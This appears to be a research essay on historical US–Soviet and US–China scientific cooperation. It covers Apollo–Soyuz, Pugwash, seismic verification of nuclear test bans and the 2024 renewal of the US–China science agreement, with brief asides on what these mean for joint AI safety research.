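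NASA had limited means of checking these explanations. Its independent safety panel had no first-hand data on Soyuz and relied on the judgment of the Americans in the working groups, who by then knew their Soviet partners well. One panel member watched docking tests in Moscow, and the panel questioned Bushuyev in Houston after Lunney had carefully prepared him. The ground tests of the docking gear were much better evidence, because engineers from both countries watched the two halves lock together. For the rest of Soyuz, NASA depended on what the Soviets told it, the craft's flight record and the success of Soyuz 16.

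The two sides sometimes disagreed about secrecy. The Soviets offered to tell NASA the Soyuz 16 launch date five days ahead if NASA kept it from the press. Lunney replied that he would rather not be told the date until he could make it public. He learned of the flight by telephone after the launch, and American stations then tracked it as planned.

### Did technology leak?

*Aviation Week*'s editor called the flight "foolish and feckless", and other critics called it a "costly space circus". Another nickname was "the great wheat deal in the sky", after the cheap American grain that Moscow had bought in 1972. Time's *Appointment in Space* reported the complaint that only the Russians stood to gain, in prestige and in access to better technology, and noted that the United States had built the only major new hardware, the docking module, for $100 million.

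William Proxmire, a Democratic senator whose subcommittee oversaw NASA's budget, was the mission's most persistent opponent. In June 1975 he called in Carl Duckett, the CIA's head of science and technology, for a secret briefing. According to a CIA memo on the session, *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975), Duckett expected very few technical benefits for the United States and thought the mission had to be judged on its politics. He considered the Soviet gains "fairly minimal" as well, because much of the information on Apollo was already public. He thought the Soviets would benefit mainly from seeing how efficiently Americans trained.

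Proxmire was not persuaded. He got part of the testimony declassified, including Duckett's doubt that the Soviets could control two missions at once, and asked NASA to delay the flight until the cosmonauts already aboard Salyut 4 had come home. NASA refused, saying the Soviets would use separate control centres and teams. On the eve of the launch, Proxmire used CIA data to claim that there had been "some technology flow" to the Soviet Union, mainly because the Soviets had watched how Americans managed a programme.

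The project's managers partly agreed with its harshest critic. Kraft thought management was the one thing the Soviets might have learned, though he doubted they could apply it to their own way of working. Since both sides identified the same leak, it was probably real. It was probably also small, because Apollo was about to retire. For example, NASA lent the Soviets an Apollo radio but was already replacing that model for the Shuttle, and Kraft's colleagues thought it useless to anyone who couldn't make the components.

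Less is documented about what the Americans withheld. Duckett assured the senators that NASA was taking all necessary precautions with classified technology, but the memo doesn't list them. The CIA certainly withheld what it knew of the Soviet programme. Duckett warned that most of his briefing came from extremely sensitive sources, and that a version without that material would mislead. Proxmire's release in July 1975 made a little of it public.

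### Twenty years until the next docking

American engineers wanted the cooperation to continue after the flight. In October 1973 they proposed a wider tunnel and more latches so that the docking gear could serve larger ships, but the Soviets put off any discussion of future work until after the flight. By the winter of 1975–76 the two governments were quarrelling over Soviet and Cuban involvement in Angola's civil war.

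The two countries still renewed the space agreement in May 1977, for five years. NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences also set up working groups on a flight that would join the Shuttle to a Salyut station. *Apollo-Soyuz II (1974)* (2023), an article on a spaceflight history blog, describes this as a formal agreement that the mission should occur. The OTA's more cautious history is probably right that the two sides agreed only to study whether the flight was feasible, on the assumption that it would take place in 1981. In September 1978 NASA announced that the talks had ended while the government reviewed its policy. After the invasion of Afghanistan, NASA took the State Department's advice and gave up the work.

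The United States let the agreement lapse in 1982 as one of its sanctions over Poland. The working groups dissolved, but some small scientific projects continued. A Soviet satellite carried four American medical devices in 1983, under arrangements made before the lapse. Three American instruments flew on the Soviet probes to Venus and Halley's Comet because West German and Hungarian partners had included them in their own contributions. A satellite system for finding ships and aircraft in distress, which the two countries shared with Canada and France, kept running. Apollo–Soyuz, the most famous project, had no successor for two decades. The work that continued through the worst years was modest, and either had a purpose of its own or involved other countries.

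In 1984 Reagan called for renewed space cooperation, and Congress passed a resolution supporting it. American scientists consulted for the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985) advised starting with modest but scientifically substantive exchanges and keeping a large mission as a distant goal. The 1972 agreement had taken roughly the opposite approach, putting the large mission first. In April 1987 the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed a new agreement that largely followed the scientists' advice. It listed 16 projects in fields such as planetary science and space medicine, but no joint crewed flight.

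American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until after the Soviet Union had dissolved. In June 1992, George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed to send an American to Russia's Mir station and to dock a Shuttle with it. When Atlantis reached Mir in June 1995, it used a Russian-built docking mechanism descended from the 1975 design. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, who led the Soviet docking group for Apollo–Soyuz, had revised that design in the 1980s for a Soviet shuttle. A later version connects the Russian-built first module of the International Space Station to the American side.

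### Did 1975 make the later work possible?

NASA says the flight "paved the way" for later partnerships. The docking mechanism supports that claim in a narrow sense, since engineers in the 1990s had a tested design and knew that their two organisations could work together.

The timing is evidence against any broader achievement, because relations between the two governments worsened within months of the flight. The Shuttle–Salyut plan then failed while the engineers who had made 1975 work were still available and willing. The politics changed before 1995. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) attributes the new projects to the "broad political rapprochement" with the former Soviet states, and calls them unimaginable only a few years earlier.

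The end of the Cold War therefore better explains why the later cooperation happened at all. The 1975 flight probably made that cooperation quicker and cheaper, but it is hard to say by how much, because the Soviets had their own reasons to keep improving the docking gear. The Ezells had recognized this limit on the flight's influence in 1976, when they wrote that NASA's team knew the decision to cooperate or compete "was not theirs to make".

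### The ban on working with China

American law now prevents NASA from trying anything similar with China. Since April 2011, Congress has included the Wolf Amendment, named after the Virginia Republican Frank Wolf, in its spending laws. It forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral projects with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically authorises them. Wolf cited the theft of technology and China's human rights record. NASA can be exempted if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies to Congress that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses. The clause also allows projects with several countries, and some contact continues. In 2021, for example, NASA obtained the orbital data of a Chinese spacecraft at Mars to check for collisions.

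Proxmire had most of the same worries about technology in 1975, but he could only hold hearings and issue press releases while the president's project went ahead. Reagan's officials let the space agreement lapse in 1982 and signed another in 1987 without a vote in Congress, whereas under the 2011 clause a president who wanted a joint flight with China would have to satisfy the exception or get Congress to change the law. The ban may have kept some American knowledge from China, but China still built its own space station, which has had crews aboard since 2021.

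The clause is only a few lines in a yearly spending bill. The same bill funds the main American agency for testing AI, so Congress could restrict joint AI safety research in the same way.

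## How did unofficial meetings of scientists affect arms control?

Governments signed the 1972 agreements and later let several of them lapse. By 1972, scientists from the two blocs had been meeting for fifteen years in a forum that no government had founded. In 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein shortly before his death, that warned of nuclear war and called for an end to the arms race. Scientists who took up its call met in July 1957 at the home of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Later conferences were held around the world but kept the village's name.

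Eaton paid for the first conference but became an awkward patron because he was openly friendly towards the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* recounts that in September 1960 a news agency quoted Eaton as saying the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Remarks like this made it harder for American participants to seem independent.

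Participants came to the Pugwash meetings by invitation and as individuals. The sessions were private, and people could use what they heard but did not attribute it. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Pugwash 1962*, described the traditional format as small, informal and devoted to one subject. About 50 people attended the conference on disarmament at Cambridge in August 1962. One participant's *Notes on COSWA IX and X* (1963) cover that meeting and a larger one in London a few days later. The notes were marked "private" and went only to a limited audience.

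Discussions at these meetings could affect policy only if participants relayed them to people in power, and today's unofficial dialogues on AI depend on the same thing. Many Pugwash participants were well placed to do this. Sir William Penney, who attended in 1962, had led Britain's atomic bomb project, and several Soviet participants knew members of the party leadership.

### Automatic stations for a test ban

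In 1962 the main obstacle to a ban on nuclear tests was policing underground tests. An underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does, and the United States wanted to send inspectors to the site of suspicious tremors. In August 1960 the Soviet Union had offered three inspections, compared with the 20 the United States suggested, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

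A month later the American chemist Linus Pauling wrote to Khrushchev with a different idea. He suggested that the Soviet government invite American and British seismologists to its stations to study, with Soviet colleagues, how to detect underground explosions. He thought this work would help prepare for a treaty. The Soviet government did not allow anything like it for almost 25 years.

At the London conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement proposing a large network of automatic seismic stations. Sealed instruments, soon nicknamed "black boxes", would record tremors, and an international authority would periodically collect and analyse the records. The support of Soviet scientists was new, although the United States had suggested in earlier talks that unmanned stations might supplement staffed ones, according to the Federation of American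 Scientists (FAS).

Khrushchev took up the idea of automatic stations three weeks after the conference closed. In a letter of 28 September, published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, he credited the British scientists Penney and Sir Edward Bullard, and offered to accept two or three stations in each nuclear power's territory and others near its borders. "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement," he wrote. He also insisted that existing detection methods were good enough and that he was accepting the stations only to remove American doubts.

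John F. Kennedy and his advisers discussed the letter the next day. The transcript, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* (Presidential Recordings Digital Edition), shows that the president was more concerned about another part of the letter, a five-year halt to underground tests while talks continued, which he called "an unpoliced moratorium". His reply of 8 October, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, called the Pugwash suggestions interesting. But his scientists wanted far more than two or three stations, and some inspections as well, because the instruments would still leave the cause of some tremors in doubt.

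After the Cuban missile crisis the two sides moved closer. In January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to relocate two of the stations to suit Kennedy, according to a note in Kennedy's published papers. He also offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans had originally asked for 18 to 20, FAS reported, and came down in stages to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. In February the Soviet deputy foreign minister claimed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately accepted three stations and three inspections the previous autumn. Dean's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) addresses this claim. The governments never agreed on a number of inspections. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

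The proposal reached both leaders within about a month of a private meeting, and Khrushchev named Pugwash as its source, but the documents contain no evidence that it changed the outcome. The 1963 treaty needed no black boxes, because the US government already accepted that each country could detect the other's above-ground tests with its own equipment. Kennedy also had little political freedom to accept instruments in place of inspections. In July 1962, Chet Holifield and Henry Jackson, two leading members of Congress on nuclear matters, had warned him not to give up international control stations on Soviet soil on the basis of preliminary scientific findings (*Letter from Rep. Holifield and Sen. Jackson to President Kennedy, July 25*).

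Participants sometimes made strong claims about the meetings' influence with little evidence. Pugwash (1964) stated in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal put to the United Nations in 1962. Its evidence was that ideas discussed at Pugwash closely resembled those under discussion at the official Geneva talks, but two groups working on the same problem at the same time could easily arrive at similar ideas.

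### The case against missile defences

The claim that Pugwash influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty goes further and is harder to check. In the early 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which destroy incoming warheads, and some American scientists came to believe these defences would make nuclear war more likely. If one side defended its whole territory, the other's cheapest response would be to build enough extra warheads to get through. A defence would also work best against retaliation from an enemy already weakened by a first strike, so each side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

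In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists learned this reasoning from Americans at Pugwash and passed it on to their leaders. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a 2022 case study written for charitable funders, reviews his evidence for each step of that account.

The best-supported effect is that the meetings changed scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after thought the meetings had persuaded him. The Pugwash conferences had made these smaller meetings possible by introducing people who otherwise had almost no way to discuss nuclear policy with each other. The argument itself came from the Americans, and Pugwash only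 passed it on.

The link from the scientists to the leaders is weaker. A small group around the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made the treaty decision, and some Pugwash scientists and their superiors had access to that group. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences while a Soviet military official argued against them, and the dispute caught the leaders' attention. Government officials attended a related US–Soviet study group that December. Soviet diplomats later used the American reasoning. But there is very little record of any scientist making the case directly to a leader. Evangelista told an interviewer that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

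Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control success, and they heard the same argument from American officials. They may have concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case they would have given up almost nothing by accepting a ban. The case study treats this as about as likely as Evangelista's view that many in Moscow still had hopes for the technology and needed persuading. That seems fair on the existing evidence. The Soviet use of American reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because negotiators have good reason to adopt the other side's language.

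The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles and allowed each two defense sites, later cut to one. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The case study concludes that the treaty improved relations but probably did little to slow the arms race, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972.

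#### Were the Soviet delegates free agents?

Some critics think Pugwash had no real influence, and others regarded the Soviet delegates as instruments of their state. There was good reason for this suspicion. The Soviet government decided who could attend, kept watch on them, and in the early years hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. At least one Soviet participant was a KGB agent. The historian Fabian Lüscher, whose work on the early years the case study draws on, describes how delegates had to depart from the official line enough to be useful to their Western colleagues, but not so far that they risked losing their places.

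The Soviet government had loosened its control by the mid-1960s, and the open dispute of 1967 suggests that not every delegate was repeating an official position. Supervision also gave the Americans' argument another way to reach Soviet leaders, since anyone who reported on the meetings had to explain what the Americans were saying. A Soviet scientist without ties to the state would have been freer to speak but much less likely to influence a treaty. Evangelista has since written, in an ISSF review forum, that newer research by Lüscher and others provides a much fuller account of the Soviet side than he could.

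### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), moved from discussing verification to carrying it out. The Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to join it. Ronald Reagan refused, citing doubts about verification. His government was also accusing Moscow of "likely" violations of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate had not approved the treaty, but both governments said they were observing it.

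Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain why the accusation was weak. Paine worked for the NRDC, so he was hardly neutral, but the Office of Technology Assessment had reached similar technical conclusions in 1988. Seismologists estimate the size of a distant explosion from the height of the first waves to arrive. They then convert this magnitude into a yield with a formula:

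magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction

The Americans had worked out the formula's constants, A and B, from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock far below the surface weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lets the waves through more easily, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there, and without a correction the formula exaggerates Soviet yields. An American test in Alaska in 1965, above rock that also carried waves well, had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that the formula needed a correction but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

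US officials also made too much of the remaining uncertainty. A single estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, and a Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But seismologists would measure a 300-kiloton explosion at 150 kilotons or less in fewer than one case in 40. They can also improve their estimates by combining different kinds of waves. If each of Z independent methods is uncertain by a factor of K, the combined factor is e^(ln K / √Z), so when K is 2, two methods reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6 and three to 1.5. Stations inside the Soviet Union would make the other kinds of waves easier to use.

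On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. Thomas Cochran, an NRDC scientist, conceived the project, and his partner was Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy. Velikhov pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and the military, which strongly opposed the project, to allow it, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010). The Los Angeles Times reported that American seismologists began work on the first station on 9 July, installing about a dozen devices in the hills.

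According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the teams began with surface seismometers at three sites, and the Soviets built permanent stations with 300-foot boreholes for high-frequency instruments. The NRDC expected these to detect explosions as small as a few tons on the test site. The Scripps Institution in San Diego ran the stations under contract, and the first year cost the NRDC about $2.4 million. A US National Science Foundation award summary, on the site Grantome, describes the data as unique. Earlier regional recordings were made in Iran, Afghanistan and India, after the waves had crossed geologically active zones.

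The Americans were private citizens, but the Soviet side had official approval. The party's Central Committee formally endorsed the project on 9 July, the day the work began. Its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) also ordered the propaganda department to publicise the project through an interview with Velikhov in Pravda and a television report from a monitoring station. To satisfy the military, the agreement provided for the monitors to be switched off if the Soviets resumed testing, which they did in February 1987. Monitors that the host can switch off during a test cannot verify a limit on tests, but they can still show how the local rock carries seismic waves from other sources.

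The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the planned American sites only if they also watched a nuclear test in Nevada and a demonstration of an American measuring device. They declined, and the NRDC chose sites without them. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests, though the clause did not survive negotiations with the Senate. The NRDC claimed that its project had led to the vote by convincing moderate members that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed.

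The stations did have one direct successor. Once it was clear that Moscow would allow foreign instruments, a consortium of American universities called IRIS negotiated its own agreement with the Soviet Academy. This led to a joint programme with the US Geological Survey in 1988. By 1993 the programme had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union and others under construction. One was at Garm, where scientists had studied earthquakes under the 1972 environment agreement. A similar number of American stations sent data to Russia.

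Velikhov opened other sites too, but in February 1987 the Central Committee refused to let Americans see a laser test site at Sary Shagan, which the Pentagon had portrayed as an anti-satellite weapon. Committee staff feared visitors would notice how old the equipment was. The Americans got in two years later and found lasers no better than those Western factories could buy. In the same week of July 1989, they tested radiation detectors beside a nuclear-armed missile on a Soviet cruiser to see whether the instruments could detect the warhead.

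### The Joint Verification Experiment

The governments' own experiment began with a disagreement over instruments. The Reagan administration favoured CORRTEX, while the Soviets preferred seismometers many miles from the explosion. In CORRTEX, engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The administration said the result was accurate to within 30 per cent, but misjudging the distance from bomb to cable by one metre could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

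In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. That December the two governments agreed to test the verification methods against each other on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, the Los Angeles Times reported. They signed the detailed agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988. On 17 August the United States set off a bomb in Nevada with Soviet scientists present, and on 14 September the Soviet Union set one off in Kazakhstan with Americans present.

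The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans because CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to the Washington Post, above the treaty limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which it said was the planned yield. TASS had an obvious interest in making the Soviet method look more accurate. CORRTEX had not failed, however, since its stated margin of error allowed a reading slightly above 150 for a test below the limit.

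Better evidence comes from four Soviet tests whose yields a Soviet journal published in 1989. A seismic station in Norway had recorded all four, and van der Vink and Paine found that yields estimated from the recordings were within 30 per cent of the published ones, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. Four explosions is a small sample, and the US government refused to release the yields of six more, although the Soviets, who had supplied them, had given permission.

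The two governments then finished new verification rules for the threshold treaty and a companion treaty on explosions for industrial purposes. In its February 1990 report to Congress, the US administration no longer accused Moscow of "likely" violations. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously that September, and the threshold treaty was ratified on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with making this possible.

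In *Советско-американский проект* (2018), a history of the NRDC project, Amramina and Pilipenko, who work at the Moscow institute that supplied the Soviet seismologists, credit the earlier work by scientists with getting the stalled negotiations moving. The records support this less clearly, because Reagan had already invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in April 1986, a month before the NRDC signed its agreement. The private project led directly to the seismic network, but the treaty rules came from the official experiment. The private project probably made that experiment easier by getting the Soviet military used to foreign instruments.

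### Why it worked then

Much of the science was available earlier, so politics explains most of the timing. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted within months. Washington then withdrew the equipment under export controls it had imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1986 Gorbachev wanted to show that a test ban could be verified, and Velikhov had enough influence to overcome the generals' resistance. The NRDC had its own money and could sign without waiting for the White House, though some American officials gave it what it called "quiet encouragement."

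The problem also suited joint research. The two sides disagreed about a physical quantity, and they could find out whose method worked by measuring an explosion of known size. Seismometers could do this from a distance, so the Soviets would not have to show Americans the design of a bomb.

The treaty did little to restrict either side. In 1974 the head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Both countries could also test larger warheads until 1976. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the debate over CORRTEX was largely a way of delaying a complete ban, since a cable beside the bomb cannot detect a secret test. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage. The US government went on testing until Congress imposed a moratorium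 in 1992.

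## What did the US–China science agreement deliver, and why was it narrowed in 2024?

Jimmy Carter and China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, signed a science agreement in Washington on 31 January 1979, while American diplomats were negotiating a test ban with Moscow. The Congressional Research Service calls the science agreement the first major agreement between the US and Chinese governments. Nixon had hoped that the 1972 accords would improve relations with the Soviet Union. Carter likewise wanted better relations with China, but he also wanted the agreement to help counter Soviet influence.

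China had little science to offer at first. Fewer than one in 200 Chinese of college age attended college, and doctoral programmes were in disarray, according to Seligsohn and Kennedy's CSIS article. American aims then changed several times. In the 1980s and 1990s Washington used scientific ties to draw China into the global system, and Barack Obama expanded them to include work on health, energy and climate change. Later administrations treated China as a strategic competitor. By the time the agreement came up for renewal in 2023, both supporters and critics thought its terms were out of date.

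### The protocols underneath

US government agencies carried out the agreement by signing research protocols with their Chinese counterparts. The National Academies list one on high-energy physics dated the same day as the agreement. Protocols on measurement standards and atmospheric science followed on 8 May 1979, and the agencies renewed both for five years in 1984.

Under Article 11 of the 1979 text, these accords survive if the main agreement ends. But some agencies wrote protocols that expire with the main agreement, and officials had to revive those protocols when they revived the agreement in January 2018. A lapse could therefore interrupt some of the work without affecting the rest.

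Published counts of the protocols differ. The Congressional Research Service estimates 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements, while Zhang (2024) writes in *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars* that the agreement has enabled nearly 100 protocols. She is probably counting every protocol since 1979, including expired ones, and may also be counting sub-agreements. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require the State Department to hand over all the sub-agreements, so lawmakers evidently did not have a full list either.

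### What the work produced

The best-known results are in health. Seligsohn and Kennedy credit one decades-long joint study with helping to prevent millions of birth defects. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Beijing Medical University were working together on birth defects by 1991, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China* (2009), a fact sheet for the agreement's thirtieth anniversary. They studied folic acid, a vitamin that women can take around conception to prevent defects of the baby's brain and spine. The figure of millions is a rough estimate because it depends on how many women took the vitamin afterwards.

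The two countries also tracked influenza together, and Seligsohn and Kennedy call this work critical to improving the seasonal flu vaccine. During the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, a Chinese official worked at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta and dozens of CDC staff lived in China. The State Department said this arrangement kept accurate information about the outbreak moving quickly. But at other times, China reportedly withheld flu strains that American vaccine makers needed.

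Two other projects have firmer numbers. More than 100 American physicists and 50 PhDs trained and did research at the Beijing Electron Positron Collider, a particle accelerator that American and Chinese physicists worked on together. The State Department counted this as a saving for American taxpayers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded China's disease control agency $14.8 million between 2002 and 2007 for research on HIV prevention, treatment and vaccines. Seligsohn and Kennedy argue that cooperation on HIV kept China from becoming a centre of the epidemic, but nobody can check how far the disease would have spread without it.

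The State Department negotiates these agreements and wrote its list to celebrate one, so the list includes no failures. It also doesn't separate work that needed the agreement from work that would have happened anyway. The agreement probably mattered most for work that required a government's permission, since universities can write joint papers without help from diplomats. In 1983, for example, the US Geological Survey and China's earthquake agency set up a network of digital seismic stations in China, which began operating in 1987. Cooperation on nuclear safety, which had its own agreement from 1998, gave Americans a clearer view of an industry that China had until recently closed to outsiders.

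### The argument over renewal

American critics complained that China gained more from the agreement than the United States did, as others had complained about the Soviet Union. Unlike the Soviet Union, China had caught up, rising from seventh in research spending in 1991 to second by 2021 among countries that reported to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The critics attributed part of that rise to the agreement, which had provided the framework for Chinese students to come to the United States. In 2023 about 124,000 Chinese graduate students were studying there, while 469 Americans were studying in China.

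The critics' most specific evidence was that in 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came out of projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. A conflict between the agreement and Chinese law may have contributed. The agreement called for the partners to share intellectual property, but a Chinese regulation gave any improvement in an imported technology to whoever made it, which for work done in China usually meant the Chinese partner. According to China IPR, a blog on Chinese intellectual property law, the regulation came from China's cabinet and outranked an agreement negotiated by the science ministry.

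The first Trump administration challenged that regulation at the World Trade Organization in March 2018, and China revised it a year later. In the meantime, the two governments added an annex to the science agreement, excerpted in the U.S. State Department's *Intellectual Property Amendment to U.S.-China Science and Technology Protocol* (2018). The annex required each side to ensure, by contract if necessary, that the other could obtain the rights due to it. It also allowed visiting researchers to negotiate who would own their inventions.

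By 2023, critics in Congress were talking more about military risk. In June that year, Elise Stefanik and other lawmakers urged the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, to let the agreement expire. One of their examples was the US Agriculture Department's joint work with China on analysing drone images to manage irrigation, according to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*. The same kind of image analysis might also have military uses. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, went further and said the cooperation amounted to "the greatest outpouring of American scientific and technology expertise in history".

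The House of Representatives passed a milder measure on 9 September 2024. The *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), or H.R. 5245, would not have ended the agreement, and it described scientific cooperation with China as potentially "a useful tool" of foreign policy. Its findings included complaints that China had withheld avian flu strains and had cut off access in 2019 to coronavirus research in Wuhan that the United States had helped to pay for. The bill would have required the secretary of state to send Congress the full text of any renewal, with a justification and a risk assessment, 15 days before it took effect. The Congressional Research Service gives the notice period in the proposed legislation as 30 days, so the House may have shortened it.

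The bill also provided for a yearly report for five years. The first was to list every joint project since 1979, estimate what the agreement cost to run, and judge how far it had helped China's economy and military. Congress had required a similar report every two years under a 2002 defence law but repealed the requirement in 2016, so neither side in the 2024 debate had an up-to-date official account of what the agreement had achieved. ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* reported that Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat who defended the research because it helped prevent disease and reduce pollution, also wanted more oversight.

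Many American academics wanted to keep the agreement, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service. Their case had changed since 1979 because Americans could now learn from Chinese science. By 2015 American researchers wrote more papers with Chinese co-authors than with British ones. Supporters said the agreement also gave Americans access to large groups of patients and long-term health studies. Seligsohn and Kennedy add that working with Chinese scientists lets the United States see what is happening inside China's scientific establishment.

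Supporters and critics agreed that China had caught up. Critics expected it to shut Americans out of each field as it became strong there, while supporters thought a stronger China made a better partner. The cases of the flu strains and the Wuhan laboratory support the critics' view where data could embarrass the Chinese government or have commercial value. They are weaker evidence about earthquakes or crop pests, where China has less reason to hide anything.

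### The protocol of December 2024

The US–China science agreement lapsed twice despite two six-month extensions. It expired on 27 August 2023, and the two governments signed the first extension four days later. The second extension ran out on 27 August 2024, and the governments did not renew the agreement until 13 December, when they signed a protocol that amended it and extended it for five years from the August date.

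The night before the renewal, fourteen Republican lawmakers wrote to Blinken asking him to wait until Donald Trump returned to office. Seligsohn told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*U.S. and China renew science and tech pact*, 2024) that she doubted the new administration would have renewed the agreement. She thought the extra safeguards were partly there to make it acceptable to Trump's officials. The 1979 text has no procedure for one side to leave early, and the agreement's new term ends in August 2029, seven months after Trump's does. The lawmakers thus had a point that Trump's successor would make the next decision on renewal.

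#### Who and what it covers

Article 4 of the 1979 agreement committed the two governments to encouraging contacts between universities and other institutions as well as between government agencies. The new protocol covers only cooperation between governments. American officials said this changed little because they saw the agreement as having only ever governed the government's own work. China had read the old text as support for scientific exchange in general. Seligsohn and Kennedy think it is unclear whether the change will affect nongovernmental work with Chinese scientists. China IPR objects that the protocol no longer covers private researchers, who are often more at risk than officials when relations are bad.

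The agreement also covers fewer subjects. Seligsohn and Kennedy say it now focuses on the hard sciences, while the old text also had room for social science and the humanities. American officials described its scope as basic research in fields such as weather, oceanography and geology. Agencies can still work together on tsunami warnings, flu data, air quality and farm pests. *US, EU, Japan tighten research security as China dominance grows* (2025), an article on a University of Marburg page, suggests that "renewal" may be a misleading word for so large a cut.

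#### Does it exclude AI?

American officials said the agreement excludes "critical or emerging technologies", the government's term for fields it treats as strategic, including AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. The State Department's written statement was slightly different: "This Agreement does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies." Neither wording names AI. ABC News' report does, but in the reporter's own explanation of the term. China's science ministry announced the renewal in a single sentence that mentioned no exclusion.

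The State Department published the protocol in April 2025. None of the clauses specialists have quoted from it mentions AI, and Seligsohn and Kennedy do not list the exclusion of AI among the three main changes they find in the text. China IPR interprets the text as avoiding sensitive technologies and requiring the US government to clear technical collaboration in advance. The best evidence that the agreement excludes AI is therefore what American officials have said about it, and their view matters because every project has to pass their security review.

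The difference between "excludes" and "does not facilitate the development of" could matter for safety research. An official who wanted to approve a joint study of how AI models fail could argue that it develops nothing, while an opponent could argue that its findings might help make models more capable. Under the current process the opponent would probably win, because any agency in the review can object and no one in Congress is pressing for the project.

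#### Protection for researchers

Only one of the two clauses on researchers' safety that Seligsohn and Kennedy present as new is a real addition. Under it, neither party "should" engage in arbitrary detention, harassment or exit bans. The other, a "best efforts" promise on entry, exit and access, nearly repeats the wording of Article 7 of the 1979 text, which the USC U.S.-China Institute reproduces. That older promise uses the binding "shall", so the new protection is probably weaker in law, though it is more important.

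The clause also covers only activities under the agreement, which now means government projects. It would probably not protect an American anthropologist doing fieldwork in a Chinese village for her university, although scholars like her were the reason for it. China had its own concerns about how the United States treated Chinese scientists, Wang and Hao reported in *清楚彼此关切,合作取得重要突破!中美科技合作协定续签5年*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The clause applies equally to both countries, so Beijing could also invoke it.

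#### Data

A new annex on data transparency and reciprocity gives agencies a way to exchange government data if they choose to. American officials had wanted this because Chinese data became harder to work with after China passed its Data Security Law in 2021. VOA reported that the agreement had not made clear what protection an American researcher would have when taking Chinese data out of the country. The agreement does now have a procedure for disputes.

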